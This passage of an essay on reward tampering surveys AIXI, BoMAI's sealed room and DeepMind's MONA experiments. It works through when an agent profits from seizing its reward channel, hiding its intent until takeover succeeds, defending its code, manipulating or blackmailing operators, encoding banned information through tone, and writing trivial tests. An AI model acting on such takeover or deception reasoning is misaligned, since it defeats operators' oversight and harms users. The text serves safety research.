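The negative result uses a very simple environment. The agent outputs a 0 or a 1, and its reward is a copy of that bit. An agent that could press its own reward button would be in a similar position. For some sequences of actions, the probability the joint mixture gives to the next reward matching the action does not converge to 1, and the probability it gives to the whole sequence of rewards shrinks towards 0. Under AIXI's ordinary mixture, the probability of the whole sequence always stays above a fixed positive number. The joint mixture can fail in this way only when the sequence of actions is uncomputable.

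The positive result requires the agent to rescale its predictions. The probabilities that Solomonoff induction gives to the possible next symbols can sum to less than 1, because some programs stop printing. If the agent rescales them at each step to sum to exactly 1, joint AIXI's mixture learns to predict every deterministic environment in AIXI's class, whatever actions the adversary picks. So in the copying environment, the original mixture keeps reserving its missing confidence for the sequence ending, not for the wrong reward.

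Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether joint AIXI would ever choose the actions that cause trouble, and they doubt that the positive result extends to environments that involve chance. The paper doesn't show that ordinary AIXI would fail to understand its reward channel, so these theorems don't strengthen the argument that ordinary AIXI wouldn't seize that channel.

### The price of dying

The missing probability also gives AIXI an attitude to its own death. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, define an agent's death as the point at which the environment returns no further percept. The probability of dying after action a, given the history h, is then whatever the probabilities of the possible percepts leave over:

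$$L(h,a)=1-\sum_{e}\nu(e\mid h,a)$$

Here ν is the agent's model of the environment and e runs over the possible percepts. A future without percepts adds no terms to the total reward, so the agent values death the same as a reward of 0 in every remaining cycle. It does this without special programming or an explicit representation of death.

Whether 0 is a good or bad outcome depends on the scale of the rewards. The agent in the earlier example has 1,000 cycles left and can earn 800 by honest work or 950 by seizing the reward channel. The right-hand column shows the results when 1 is subtracted from every reward.

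| Plan | Total with rewards from 0 to 1 | Total with rewards from −1 to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Work honestly | 800 | −200 |
| Seize the channel | 950 | −50 |
| Die at once | 0 | 0 |

Subtracting 1 leaves seizing the reward signal 150 points ahead of honest work but moves death from last place to first. Martin and colleagues prove a general version of this result for an agent that already knows its true environment. If rewards are never negative and some action has a value above zero, the agent avoids any action that is certain to kill it immediately. If rewards are always negative, it takes such an action whenever one is available.

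They suggest that designers could use this as a tripwire. An agent with negative rewards would have a reason to destroy itself once it was able to, so it might never reach a dangerous level of intelligence. They also point out that a suicidal agent is itself dangerous, and that giving it a reasonably safe way to die is a hard design problem. Tampering could also defeat the tripwire. If the input register can hold a positive number, an agent that seizes the channel can write one there, and would then prefer staying alive to death again.

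AIXI doesn't know its environment and has to estimate its risk of dying from experience. This misleads it, because the only event that could correct a mistaken belief that it is safe is its own death, from which it learns nothing. For example, the true environment might give the agent a 1 per cent chance of dying in each cycle, while a safe alternative predicts the same percepts in the same proportions but never lets the agent die. Each cycle of survival has a probability of 0.99 in the true environment and 1 in the safe alternative. If the two start with equal weight, the safe alternative has about 20 times the weight of the true environment after 300 cycles. Only about 5 per cent of agents would live that long, but all of them would wrongly favour the safe alternative.

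Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of its risk of dying goes to 0 for the actions it actually takes, whatever the true risk is. If it always takes a safe action instead of jumping off a cliff, for example, it becomes sure that it will live forever but may still believe that the jump would kill it.

### An agent that guards its code

Ring and Orseau's result about survival concerns a different agent, although it seems to support the opposite conclusion. In the second half of their paper, the agent's code is inside the environment, which can read and rewrite it, and an infinitely fast computer outside the environment runs whatever code is there. The agent's action has three parts: a program for the delusion box, an ordinary action, and a proposed next version of its own code.

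The most important change is in how the agent evaluates the future. Write V(h, a) for the value of taking action a after history h, and c for the code that the environment hands back:

$$\text{AIXI: }\ \max_a V(h,a)\qquad\qquad\text{Ring and Orseau's agent: }\ V(h,c(h))$$

AIXI's formula assumes that the agent will take the best action next time, so it leaves out the possibility that bad code will make bad choices. Ring and Orseau's agent can foresee this because it assumes that it will take whatever action the returned code picks.

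Ring and Orseau compare this agent with a survival agent, whose score is 1 in each cycle in which its code is still the original and 0 otherwise. They show that the two behave identically under three special conditions:

- The code can only be the original or a "simpleton" that always does the same thing and makes the delusion box deliver a reward of 0.
- The agent can still see the true reward elsewhere in its percept, so using the box doesn't blind it.
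- The agent already knows its environment and acts optimally in it.

An agent with its original code sets the box to deliver a reward of 1, while an agent that has lost its code becomes the simpleton and gets 0. The reward is therefore 1 in exactly the cycles in which the code is intact, so maximising total reward also maximises the code's survival. Ring and Orseau think the result has a more general meaning and expect learning agents to end up behaving the same way, but they offer this as a reasonable assumption.

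The argument relies heavily on the replacement being a simpleton. If the replacement code also set the box to 1, the agent would lose no reward by being replaced and would have no reason to resist. The agent protects its code only as a means to high future rewards. The result supports the prediction that an agent that successfully tampers with its reward will defend itself if whatever might replace it would let the reward drop. It doesn't show that AIXI would do so, because AIXI can't consider what its altered code would choose.

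### One theft or a long occupation

A single act of tampering happens entirely in the environment. The robot clips the battery to the wire, and the next percept carries a reward of 1. AIXI can represent the plan, carry it out and learn from the result without modeling its own processor.

To hold the channel for years, AIXI has to deal with two kinds of threat, one of which is repair. If an electrician removes the battery, the reward falls but percepts keep arriving, so AIXI sees what happened and can plan to prevent it next time. It could lock the door, hide the wire or deceive the electrician. These are ordinary actions with ordinary consequences, and the boundary between AIXI and its environment doesn't stop AIXI from planning any of them.

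The other threat is damage to the computation, which AIXI is bad at guarding against. It can't tell from its history when heat has corrupted its choices, and it stopped receiving pain signals when it fixed its reward at a constant value. It can still infer some danger from seeing other machines break, since "anvils crush processors" is a shorter rule than "anvils crush every processor except this one". But with each risky cycle it survives, it assigns more probability to the rule with the exception.

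This could change the agent's plans a lot. In the earlier hundred-year example, cutting the yearly risk of losing the reward from 1 to 0.1 per cent was worth about 32 years of full reward. If the agent has concluded from its survival that the risk is only 0.01 per cent, it would expect to gain only about half a year by removing the risk altogether. It may then not bother with spare generators and a better cooling system. Martin and colleagues' theorem describes the long run, though, and doesn't give a date by which the agent will have become this careless.

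AIXI's carelessness about its processor would be hard to exploit in practice. Anyone able to smash the processor can usually also take the battery off the wire, so AIXI has strong reason to keep that person out. Its defenses against people removing the battery would also stop most deliberate attacks on the machine. The remaining threats are mostly accidents, wear and overheating, along with attacks from a distance that leave the reward channel alone until the agent is destroyed.

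### Universes that contain the agent

The embedded framework that Meulemans and colleagues published in late 2025 removes the boundary between agent and environment. Each hypothesis is a whole universe that generates both the agent's actions and its percepts, so the agent is uncertain about itself in the same way it is uncertain about everything else. One of these hypotheses is a universe in which heat changes the agent's later decisions, so the agent can learn about this effect from experience.

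Joint AIXI also predicts its own actions, but its hypotheses don't include the process that produces them. The 2025 framework fixes this with an idealised oracle that every program may consult. The oracle answers questions about what programs will do, including those that consult it, and it answers at random where a definite answer would contradict itself. With the right oracle, the hypotheses include the true universe and the agent within it, so on-policy prediction is again guaranteed to be accurate, although the agents are still uncomputable.

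The boundary between AIXI and its environment makes it harder for AIXI to control its reward channel for long, and an embedded agent avoids much of this difficulty. It can work out that if a fan failed, its processor would overheat and it would make mistakes that let the electrician in. It can also make better use of copies of itself. AIXI can't use its own reasoning to predict what a copy will do, but an embedded agent treats its own choice as evidence about the choices of similar agents. Meulemans and colleagues show that this can lead identical copies to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma. Copies guarding one another's reward channels would be well placed to cooperate too.

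But an agent that predicts its own behaviour may not trust itself. Wyeth describes an agent that swims very well and wants to get from one island to another. Once it jumps in, it can choose to swim or drown. An agent that plans every step in advance jumps, because it knows it will choose to swim. An agent that only predicts its later choices may stay on the beach because it isn't sure it will swim, so it never gets the evidence that would reassure it. Wyeth thinks some trade-off is inherent, because an agent that takes its future actions for granted can't also reason about radiation corrupting them.

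When seizing the reward channel takes many steps, the agent's decision depends on how much it trusts itself to follow its plan. If a failed attempt ends all reward, the agent with 1,000 cycles left needs a chance of success above 84 per cent. Assume that the attempt takes 50 cycles and fails only if the agent lapses in at least one of them. If the agent trusts itself to follow the plan with probability 99.5 per cent in each cycle, its chance of finishing is about 78 per cent, and it does not make the attempt. At 99.7 per cent, the chance is about 86 per cent, and it does. Self-trust has little effect on the decision when tampering takes only one step.

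Nobody has yet shown that experience reliably builds this kind of trust. Wyeth gave a proof that an agent with enough self-trust acts almost optimally, but has since marked it as broken. Meulemans and colleagues prove that agents that plan only a fixed number of steps ahead can permanently fail to reach the best response to their own beliefs, even when the truth is among their hypotheses.

Removing the boundary also makes dogmatic beliefs easier to hold. An ordinary dogmatic agent thinks that leaving its routine would cause a disaster. An embedded agent can think that leaving would be a sign that it already lives in a low-reward universe, and that belief is enough to keep it from ever leaving. Meulemans and colleagues prove that for any deterministic policy and environment, some set of beliefs makes that policy the embedded agent's best response. The policy could be honest work or an attack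 on the reward channel, so an embedded agent's behaviour depends on its prior at least as much as AIXI's does. They leave open how such an agent could safely rewrite its own code or goals.

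## How the planning horizon changes the answer

An agent that takes over its reward channel usually loses some reward at first and makes it up later, so whether the plan is worthwhile depends on how far ahead the agent counts rewards. In AIXI, the designer sets this by choosing the last cycle m or the rate at which later rewards lose value. Depending on that choice, an agent with the same beliefs about its reward channel may leave the channel alone or seize it.

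### When a takeover breaks even

The following model is only an illustration, and nobody has measured its numbers for a real machine. Honest work earns an average reward of r̄ per step. A takeover lasts k steps, during which the agent earns c per step, where c is at most r̄. With probability p the takeover succeeds, and the agent earns the maximum reward of 1 in every remaining step. If it fails, the agent earns 0 from then on. Over m steps, the takeover beats honest work if

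$$kc+p(m-k)>\bar r\,m$$

When p is greater than r̄, this rearranges to

$$m>\frac{k(p-c)}{p-\bar r}$$

Take a takeover of 1,000 steps with a 90 per cent chance of success, during which the agent earns nothing, and honest work that earns 0.5. The break-even horizon is 2,250 steps. Honest work then brings 1,125, and so does the takeover, which has a 0.9 chance of 1,250 steps at full reward. Each of the other rows changes one of these numbers:

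| Honest reward r̄ | Chance of success p | Reward while preparing c | Tampering wins beyond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0 | 2,250 steps |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1,000 steps |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0 | 6,000 steps |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 0 | 9,000 steps |
| 0.89 | 0.9 | 0 | 90,000 steps |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | Never |

In the last row, no horizon is long enough to make the takeover worthwhile. Whenever p is no greater than r̄, the takeover earns no more than honest work during the preparation or, on average, afterwards, so extra steps don't help. When p is just above r̄, small changes in either value greatly change the break-even horizon. An agent that earns 0.89 honestly needs a horizon ten times as long as one that earns 0.8.

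The second row describes an agent that does its job properly while it prepares. It loses no reward by preparing, so tampering earns it more reward overall as soon as the horizon extends past the end of the takeover. Bengio and colleagues expect roughly this behaviour from a capable AI. They argue that it would wait until it had a workable takeover plan, because its operators might notice earlier tampering and shut it down, and that until then it would pursue ordinary reward only to avoid suspicion.

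A longer horizon also makes waiting more attractive. Suppose the agent's chance of success is 0.6 now but would be 0.9 after another 10,000 steps of honest work, with the other numbers as in the first row:

| Steps left | Always work honestly | Attack now | Work for 10,000 steps, then attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12,000 | 6,000 | 6,600 | 5,900 |
| 100,000 | 50,000 | 59,400 | 85,100 |

The agent with less time attacks immediately, though its odds of success are poor. The agent with more time first behaves well for 10,000 steps, during which its record looks the same as that of an agent that will never attack.

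The answer also depends on whether the horizon ends at a fixed step or moves forward with the agent. For example, an agent might always look 1,000 steps ahead and be able to prepare a 1,000-step takeover without losing any reward. At first it is indifferent, because the payoff comes just after its horizon. If it happens to take the first step of the preparation, only 999 steps remain, so the payoff is now within its horizon and it deliberately carries out the rest. An agent whose horizon ends at a fixed step can't come to pursue a longer plan in this way.

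### Discounting later rewards

Many agents have no last step and instead multiply each reward by a factor γ for every step of delay, with γ between 0 and 1. Honest work is then worth r̄/(1 − γ). If the agent earns nothing while it prepares, the takeover is worth γᵏp/(1 − γ), so it wins if

$$\gamma^{k}>\frac{\bar r}{p}$$

With the numbers from the first row of the table, γ has to be above about 0.9994. At that value, a reward 1,000 steps away counts for more than half as much as an immediate one.

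Discounting protects less well than a fixed cut-off if the agent loses no reward while preparing the takeover. The takeover then beats honest work for any discount factor γ above zero, because some of the later gain always remains. With γ = 0.99 and a takeover that takes 1,000 steps, the gain is only about 0.0017 of one step's full reward. Almost any loss of reward or risk during the preparation would outweigh that gain, but a designer who relies on discounting has to make sure that such a loss or risk exists.

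### A low prior against a long life

The break-even model assumes that the agent already knows tampering would work. An agent that is still comparing the distal hypothesis with the proximal one has to decide whether finding out is worth the trouble. Suppose that μ-prox takes b more bits to write than μ-dist, and that the two have predicted every reward equally well so far. The agent then gives μ-prox a probability of about 2 to the minus b. If a test costs one unit of reward, and a positive result lets the agent collect the maximum from then on, the test pays when

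$$2^{-b}(1-\bar r)\,m>1$$

Each extra bit doubles the horizon the agent needs. With r̄ = 0.5:

| Extra bits b | Horizon needed | At one step per second |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,048 steps | 34 minutes |
| 20 | 2.1 million steps | 24 days |
| 30 | 2.1 billion steps | 68 years |
| 40 | 2.2 trillion steps | 70,000 years |

A modest bias in the prior can therefore deter an agent with a short life, but a household robot that counts reward over decades would easily overcome a bias of 20 bits. If the agent still has to carry out the 1,000-step takeover after a positive test, the horizon needed at 20 bits rises only from 2.1 million to 2.6 million steps.

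Accidental evidence can shorten the horizon needed. In the earlier example, the judge's mistake of typing a 9 moved the robot's odds towards μ-prox by a factor of at least 2,700. At 20 bits, the same factor would reduce the horizon from 2.1 million steps to fewer than 800.

The doubling rule depends on the test being cheap. If μ-dist predicts that the judge will catch the agent and cut off all its reward, the test costs r̄m instead of one unit. Both sides of the comparison then grow in proportion to m, and a longer horizon no longer helps. (Leike and Hutter's dogmatic priors work for the same reason.)

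### Hutter's comparison with drugs

Hutter's reply that AIXI would probably refuse to "take drugs" assumes a long horizon, since an agent that counts reward over only a few steps loses nothing by dying afterward. He hedged by referring readers to Ring and Orseau's paper on the delusion box, and he said that many such answers would depend on how people raised the agent.

His reply amounts to a different assumption about what happens after the takeover. In the break-even model, a successful agent earns 1 per step until its planning horizon ends. If it instead earns 1 per step for 10,000 steps and then dies, with the other numbers unchanged, the takeover beats honest work only for horizons between 2,250 and 18,000 steps. Below that range, the agent doesn't have time to make up for what it loses by attempting the takeover. Above it, the honest reward it would miss after dying is worth more than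 the extra reward from the takeover, so a sufficiently far-sighted agent refuses, as Hutter expected.

Harmful reward tampering occurs in people and animals. Rats have kept stimulating their own pleasure centres, and Everitt and colleagues point out that patients with electrodes in their brains have shown similar effects. They add that hedonic drugs can be seen as raising reward directly.

But an agent that can foresee its own death 10,000 steps ahead can usually plan to prevent it. If it spends 5 per cent of its time recharging and repairing itself, earning no reward while it does, the upper limit disappears and the lower one rises only from 2,250 to about 2,400 steps. An addict often can't make such a trade because the drug impairs the judgement it requires, but tampering leaves the agent's reasoning intact.

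The harm may also fall on someone else. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) describes an agent that first earns reward by helping a person, then operates on the person's brain so that the reward arrives whether it helps or not. The agent itself suffers no damage that would give it a reason to stop.

Hutter's argument is stronger when the harm comes from the operators. If they usually catch tampering and switch the agent off, then p is low, and when p is below r̄, tampering isn't worthwhile however long the horizon. This protection lasts only while the operators can stop the agent, and the patient AI that Bengio and colleagues describe would wait until they no longer could.

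### A sealed room

A short horizon alone protects people only if every way to seize the reward channel takes longer than the horizon, and a designer can't be sure of that. A robot might need months to overpower its operators, but a program with an internet connection might need seconds. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), an agent that combines a short horizon with a physical barrier.

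BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. In each step it prints some text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. Each episode has a fixed number of steps, and BoMAI chooses its actions to maximise the reward of the current episode only. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and BoMAI gets 0 for each remaining step. The next episode starts only when an operator goes in and the door locks again.

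BoMAI can affect the outside world only after the operator leaves, and by then it has already received all the reward it tries to maximize. Taking over the outside world therefore can't increase that reward, no matter how quickly the takeover would work or how likely it is to succeed. The operator is there to judge work that no program can score, such as a research proposal, and not as a safety measure.

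The room must let no information out during an episode. Cohen and colleagues sketch a glass chamber inside two concrete shells, with a near-vacuum between the layers and a Faraday cage to block radio signals. The operator types by interrupting laser beams. If a pressure sensor detects air in either vacuum, the system erases the computer's memory and blows up the installation with the operator inside. They consider the operator's occupational risk much smaller than a coal miner's. They also check whether the operator could signal to the outside by blocking neutrinos, and find that a person stops about one every few years.

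BoMAI differs from AIXI in two other ways. It plans with the single most probable model of the world instead of the whole mixture. It also leaves exploration to a human mentor, who takes over for entire episodes, more often when BoMAI expects to learn a lot from them. The need for the mentor fades over time. Cohen and colleagues prove that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward per episode as the mentor would, if its hypotheses include the true environment and the mentor's true policy. They expect it to do far better than the mentor in practice, because no person learns everything they could from what they observe.

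### The memory cell

BoMAI chooses its actions based on its beliefs, even though the room restricts what it can actually do. A horizon limits which rewards an agent counts, but not when the events that determine those rewards happen. Cohen and colleagues noticed that BoMAI might hold a hypothesis in which these events happen after the door opens.

The computer stores each reward in memory. On one hypothesis, the reward for step 40 is the number the operator typed at step 40. On another, it is the number that a certain memory cell eventually contains. The two hypotheses give the same rewards as long as nobody alters the memory. But if BoMAI believes the second, it has a reason to trick the operator into starting something outside that will later change the cell to 1. The episode would be over by then, but on this hypothesis the change would still alter its rewards. This is the choice between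 distal and proximal hypotheses again, and shortening the episode doesn't resolve it.

Cohen and colleagues try to exclude the memory-cell hypothesis with a prior that penalises memory. Each of BoMAI's models is a program that prints observations and rewards during an episode, when it can use only a work tape of limited length. Between episodes, it has an unlimited tape but can't print anything. Each extra cell on the limited tape multiplies the program's starting weight by a number β between 0 and 1. With β = 1/2, a program that needs 40 more cells than a rival starts with about a trillionth of the rival's weight.

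A program that calculates reward from the operator's typing needs to track only the room during an episode, and can work out what happened elsewhere after the episode ends. If a program instead calculates reward from the eventual contents of the memory cell, then before it prints the reward for step 40, it has to work out what the operator will do after leaving the room and how that will affect the cell, all on the limited tape.

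Cohen and colleagues call a model benign if the rewards it predicts for an episode don't depend on outside events that the agent's actions in that episode could cause. Their safety theorem assumes that any non-benign model that predicts accurately enough along the path the agent actually follows needs more memory during an episode than the true model. Under this assumption, the probability that BoMAI eventually settles permanently on benign models approaches 1 as β approaches 0.

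The assumption is strong because it covers every model that is accurate about what the agent actually does, including models that save memory by being crude about situations the agent never meets. A very small β also delays the agent's learning, because it penalises memory that the agent needs for honest work.

Cohen and colleagues looked for evidence on a public leaderboard for OpenAI Gym, a collection of standard test environments. For each of ten environments, they looked at the agents that scored above the median and found the smallest neural network, judging size by the widest layer. In the two simplest environments, which take two and three numbers to describe, these networks had widths of 20 and 8. In the two largest, which take 24 numbers each, the widths were 400 and 1,600.

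This is weak support, and the paper presents it mainly to show that people could test the assumption. The last two environments are equally large by the paper's measure, but one needed a network four times as wide, so the figures reflect difficulty as well as size. The networks also had to score well, which they might do without modelling the whole environment. The assumption compares a room with the same room plus the outside world, and none of the ten environments contains another in this way.

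In *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, an online discussion of an earlier version of the design, Paul Christiano doubted that the theorem needed special treatment of memory. He argued that if BoMAI acts on the memory-cell hypothesis and the hypothesis is wrong, the hypothesis predicts badly and loses weight. This can happen only a finite number of times, so it eventually stops. Cohen replied that he wanted an agent that becomes safe without trying the dangerous behaviour first. Christiano answered that many other hypotheses could cause similar trouble, and that the theorem avoids them only because it concerns the limit.

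Neither the theorem nor the later prior establishes how many episodes BoMAI needs before it becomes safe. Cohen and colleagues argue informally that BoMAI can learn within a few episodes that opening the door ends its reward, which the mentor can demonstrate deliberately, but that it should take much longer to learn enough about a world it never sees to make elaborate plans there. That seems plausible, but learning the rule about the door doesn't rule out the memory-cell hypothesis, which also predicts zero reward after the door opens.

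### What can still happen inside the room

BoMAI has no reason to seize anything outside, but the operator is part of its reward channel and sits in front of the screen. Wei Dai pointed out in the same discussion that BoMAI would manipulate the operator's mind to get the maximum reward, if that were possible. Suppose five messages are enough to talk the operator into giving full marks with probability 0.9, and honest answers earn 0.5 per step. By the break-even formula, manipulation then has a higher expected reward than honest answers in any episode of at least 12 steps. Episodes long enough for useful work probably also give BoMAI enough time to benefit from manipulating the operator.

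Even without such a trick, BoMAI has a reason to give convincing answers, whether or not they are correct. Cohen and colleagues regard this as a fault that operators could safely fix by trial and error. For instance, after BoMAI makes a proposal, the operators could use the next episode to ask for the best argument that the proposal will fail. BoMAI wouldn't defend the proposal out of self-interest, because it no longer counts the reward that the proposal earned.

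Cohen and colleagues take blackmail more seriously. BoMAI could threaten to cause damage outside unless the operator gives it a high reward, and since it doesn't care about the outside world, it would have no reason to withdraw the threat afterwards. But BoMAI can act outside only through the operator, who could prevent the damage by doing nothing after leaving. They therefore doubt that such a threat would be credible.

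The rule about the door creates a different problem. Dai imagined an operator who describes some symptoms and asks whether they call for emergency treatment. If BoMAI truthfully answers yes, the operator leaves the room. With 90 steps left and an average reward of 0.8 per step, BoMAI would lose 72 units of reward, so it answers no. Cohen accepted that BoMAI suits only tasks that an operator can score without leaving.

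This restriction is the main drawback of the short horizon. It may take a year to find out whether a business plan works, but BoMAI receives its reward the same afternoon, so the operator can reward only how good the plan looks. Christiano thought that people who relied on such answers would soon fall behind competitors with less restricted AI advisers. In one variant that Cohen and colleagues propose, two myopic agents share the room, and both lose if the door opens early. They argue opposite sides of a question, so each has a reason to expose the other's errors.

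### Training one step at a time

BoMAI is far too demanding to run, but Google DeepMind has tested the idea of a short horizon on systems that exist. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, describe a training method called myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning strengthens an action if it leads to high reward at any later point in the episode. MONA counts only the reward for the action itself, plus an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later:

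$$\text{action}=\arg\max_a\,\big[\,r^{I}(s,a)+r^{A}(s,a)\,\big]$$

Here s is the current situation, r^I is the immediate reward, and r^A is the approval. The agent can still learn multi-step plans, but only if the overseer can see why each step is a good idea. Farquhar and colleagues prove that this kind of training gives the agent no incentive to control later situations and rewards. The agent still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about the current step.

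In one of their tests, a version of the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash assessed loan applications. It first summarised each application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan using only that summary. The researchers built the data so that cash flow predicted the rewarded decision 70 per cent of the time and nationality always did. The model got +1 for making the rewarded decision and −1 otherwise, so a model that ignores nationality can average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

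Under ordinary training, the model beat that ceiling. A second model checked the summaries for references to nationality and found almost none, so penalties stayed below 0.002 on a scale of 0 to 1. The first model had learned to signal nationality by tone, for example by describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the researchers swapped only the nationalities, its score fell sharply. The model trained with MONA scored about 0.4 with or without the swap.

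In another test, the model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Ordinary training led it to write the same trivial test ten times. When the task was to sort a list, it tested only a list that was already sorted, and its code returned the list unchanged. The model trained with MONA earned less reward during training but wrote better programs, as measured by separate high-quality tests.

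The test closest to reward seizure takes place on a small grid, where an agent is supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera points at the hole, and the episode ends when it detects a box going in. If the agent first blocks the camera with one of the two boxes, it can push both into the hole and collect two rewards of 1. Each step subtracts 0.01 and an episode lasts at most 50 steps, so the second reward always outweighs the penalty for the extra steps if the agent counts reward over the whole episode.

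Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reports the final rates from the data that DeepMind released for neural-network agents in this environment:

| Training | Blocks the camera | Does the intended task |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with ideal approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |

MONA also worked when the agent started training with a policy of always blocking the camera. The agent unlearned the trick, so MONA can remove this behavior as well as keep agents from discovering it.

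Farquhar and colleagues then lengthened the horizon gradually, using an agent that computes its plans exactly. Camera-blocking became more common as the horizon grew. When blocking the camera took up to three boxes, the agent started cheating only at longer horizons. Both results fit the break-even formula, in which a takeover with a larger k needs a larger m. But the relationship doesn't always hold. In a small decision problem from the paper, an agent that looks one step ahead ends with a total of 91, and an agent that looks two steps ahead ends with −91. Farquhar and colleagues also warn that a short-sighted agent can begin a longer scheme by accident if the opening moves happen to be rewarded immediately.

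In MONA, the overseer looks ahead instead of the agent, so the result depends on where the approval comes from. When Farquhar and colleagues based the approval on the decisions that a fixed copy of the model made from each loan summary, the agent learned to sway the copy through the summary's tone, and nationality affected the decisions again. If the approval only reflects how things turned out, MONA becomes ordinary reinforcement learning.

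The 99.9 per cent in the table relied on approval computed from a perfect solution to the task, which no real overseer has. Heath replaced that approval with simple classifiers trained to recognise intended and cheating behaviour. In the best run, the agent never blocked the camera but did the intended task only 11.9 per cent of the time. These were small pilots, with at most 3,072 training steps compared with about a million in the original. The agent also had little chance to cheat, because it failed at nearly everything.

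Even with good approval, MONA doesn't prevent tampering that takes one step. In the programming test, a model could write code that recognises each test case and returns the expected answer. If a single message could win over BoMAI's operator, training on one message at a time would still reward sending it.

MONA can also reduce performance. An agent trained this way can outperform its overseer, because judging a step is often easier than thinking of it, but it won't learn strategies that the overseer can't recognise as good. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol. Top players at first took the move for a blunder and recognised it as brilliant only after the game, so an overseer would probably have rated it poorly. For this reason, and because they thought developers could still detect and correct most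 cheating, Farquhar and colleagues advised against training the systems of early 2025 with MONA. They proposed it for much more capable systems.

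## Agents that maximise something other than the reward signal

AIXI combines a universal predictor with an objective, and a designer can keep the predictor but replace the objective. If the new agent still tampers with its inputs, reward can't be the whole cause. Ring and Orseau made this comparison with three agents that receive no reward. They gave each one a delusion box, which lets an agent rewrite its own inputs.

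### Three agents without a reward

The goal-seeking agent scores once, when it reaches its goal, and each step of delay halves the score. It recognises the goal from its observations alone. Suppose three particular observations count as success, and honest work takes ten steps to produce them. Honest work is then worth at most 2⁻¹⁰. The box could show the same observations in three steps, so using it is worth at least 2⁻³P, where P is the probability that the box exists. The agent uses the box once P exceeds 2⁻⁷, or 1/128. The reward maximiser's threshold was never below 1/2, so the goal-seeking agent needs much less evidence that the box exists.

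The prediction-seeking agent scores 1 whenever it correctly predicts its next observation. It makes some mistakes while learning a complicated world, but it can instead program the box to show only zeros and predict zeros every time. Ring and Orseau argue that it will do something like this, and so stop observing the world outside the box, once environments that contain a box have more than half of the remaining weight. Solomonoff induction alone can't make its data easier to predict, because it takes no actions.

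The knowledge-seeking agent tries to rule out as many environments as possible. Its score is minus the total weight of the environments that still fit its history, measured a fixed number of steps ahead. Suppose eight equally weighted environments remain. All eight contain a box that lets the agent replace its observations with the output of its own program, but they differ in what lies beyond the box. If the agent uses the box, all eight environments predict the output correctly, so it rules none out. If it looks at the world, three observations that each rule out half of the remaining environments leave only one. The agent can't learn what lies beyond the box by using it, so constant use would lower its score. Ring and Orseau argue this for a version that already knows its environment, and only expect the learning version to behave similarly.

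Avoiding the box doesn't make this agent useful or safe, because its score doesn't depend on what people want. Maximising that score may not even lead to worthwhile knowledge. When all the hypotheses are deterministic programs, each random bit roughly halves the total weight of those that survive, so watching static on a television would keep improving the score.

The three agents that use the box each maximise a score computed from their inputs. The score measures reward for one agent, signs of success for another, and how easy the inputs are to predict for the third. An agent must be able to predict the effects of tampering to plan it, but the incentive comes from having an objective that forged inputs can satisfy.

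### Caring about the world and not the reading

*Maximise Expected Utility, not Expected Perception of Utility* (JGWeissman, 2010) describes an agent with a utility function, a rule that scores possible states of the world. The agent can either make the world fairly good or make itself falsely believe that the world is excellent. As an illustration, the honest plan might lead to a world worth 6, and the deceptive plan to a world worth 2 that the agent will later score at 10. The agent will deceive itself if it maximises the later score, but it will choose the honest plan, by 6 to 2, if it uses what it knows now to score the world each plan would produce. AIXI resembles the self-deceiving agent because it maximises a number that will later appear in a register.

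Dewey's proposal in *Learning What to Value* is an agent that doesn't know its utility function at the start and treats experience as evidence about it. People supply the rule for what counts as evidence. The agent, which Dewey calls a value learner, picks the action a with the highest value of

$$\sum_{h}P(h\mid a)\sum_{U}P(U\mid h)\,U(h)$$

Here h is a possible future history and U is a candidate utility function. The score is not stored in a register that the agent could overwrite, but the agent can influence the evidence it receives. *Value learners and wireheading* illustrates Dewey's rule with a drone that can deliver a sandwich to your workplace or your home. Suppose the drone thinks you want it at work with probability 0.8, but would reach your workplace with probability 0.5 and your home with probability 0.9. Flying to work is worth 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, and flying home is worth 0.2 ×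 0.9 = 0.18. If the drone can pester you into texting "home", and its rule treats every text as conclusive evidence of what you want, flying home becomes worth 0.9.

*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) distinguishes this shifting of evidence towards easily satisfied utility functions from direct wireheading, in which an agent fakes its inputs to satisfy a utility function it already has. The drone would stop pestering you if its rule ignored texts it had provoked. Everitt and colleagues discuss learning processes built on this principle, in which the agent's actions can't change what it should expect to learn about its goal. They warn that such an agent may still want to learn faster, for instance by forcefully interrogating the user.

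### A lamp and a camera

*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2012) defines utility over the agent's model of the world. The agent infers a model from everything it has seen and done, then computes utility from the state of that model. Hibbard compares this to how he cares about his dogs. When they are out of sight, he judges their happiness from his belief that they are resting in the kitchen, not from what he can currently see.

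One of Hibbard's examples, written in true-or-false variables, works like a lamp watched by a camera. Every fourth step, the lamp is randomly set to on or off. At each step, the agent predicts the lamp's next state, and it can also make the camera show whatever it chooses. The agent scores 1 when its prediction matches the lamp in its model. If it leaves the camera working, it is certain on three steps out of four and guesses on the other, so it averages 0.875. Faking the picture would force it to guess every time and lower its average to 0.5.

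Now put AIXI in the same room and pay it a reward of 1 whenever its bet matches the picture:

| Plan | Hibbard's agent | AIXI |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the camera alone | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| Make the picture agree with the bet | 0.5 | 1 |

AIXI and Hibbard's agent both predict exactly what faking the picture would do, but only AIXI fakes it. This is strong evidence that the objective matters more here than predictive accuracy.

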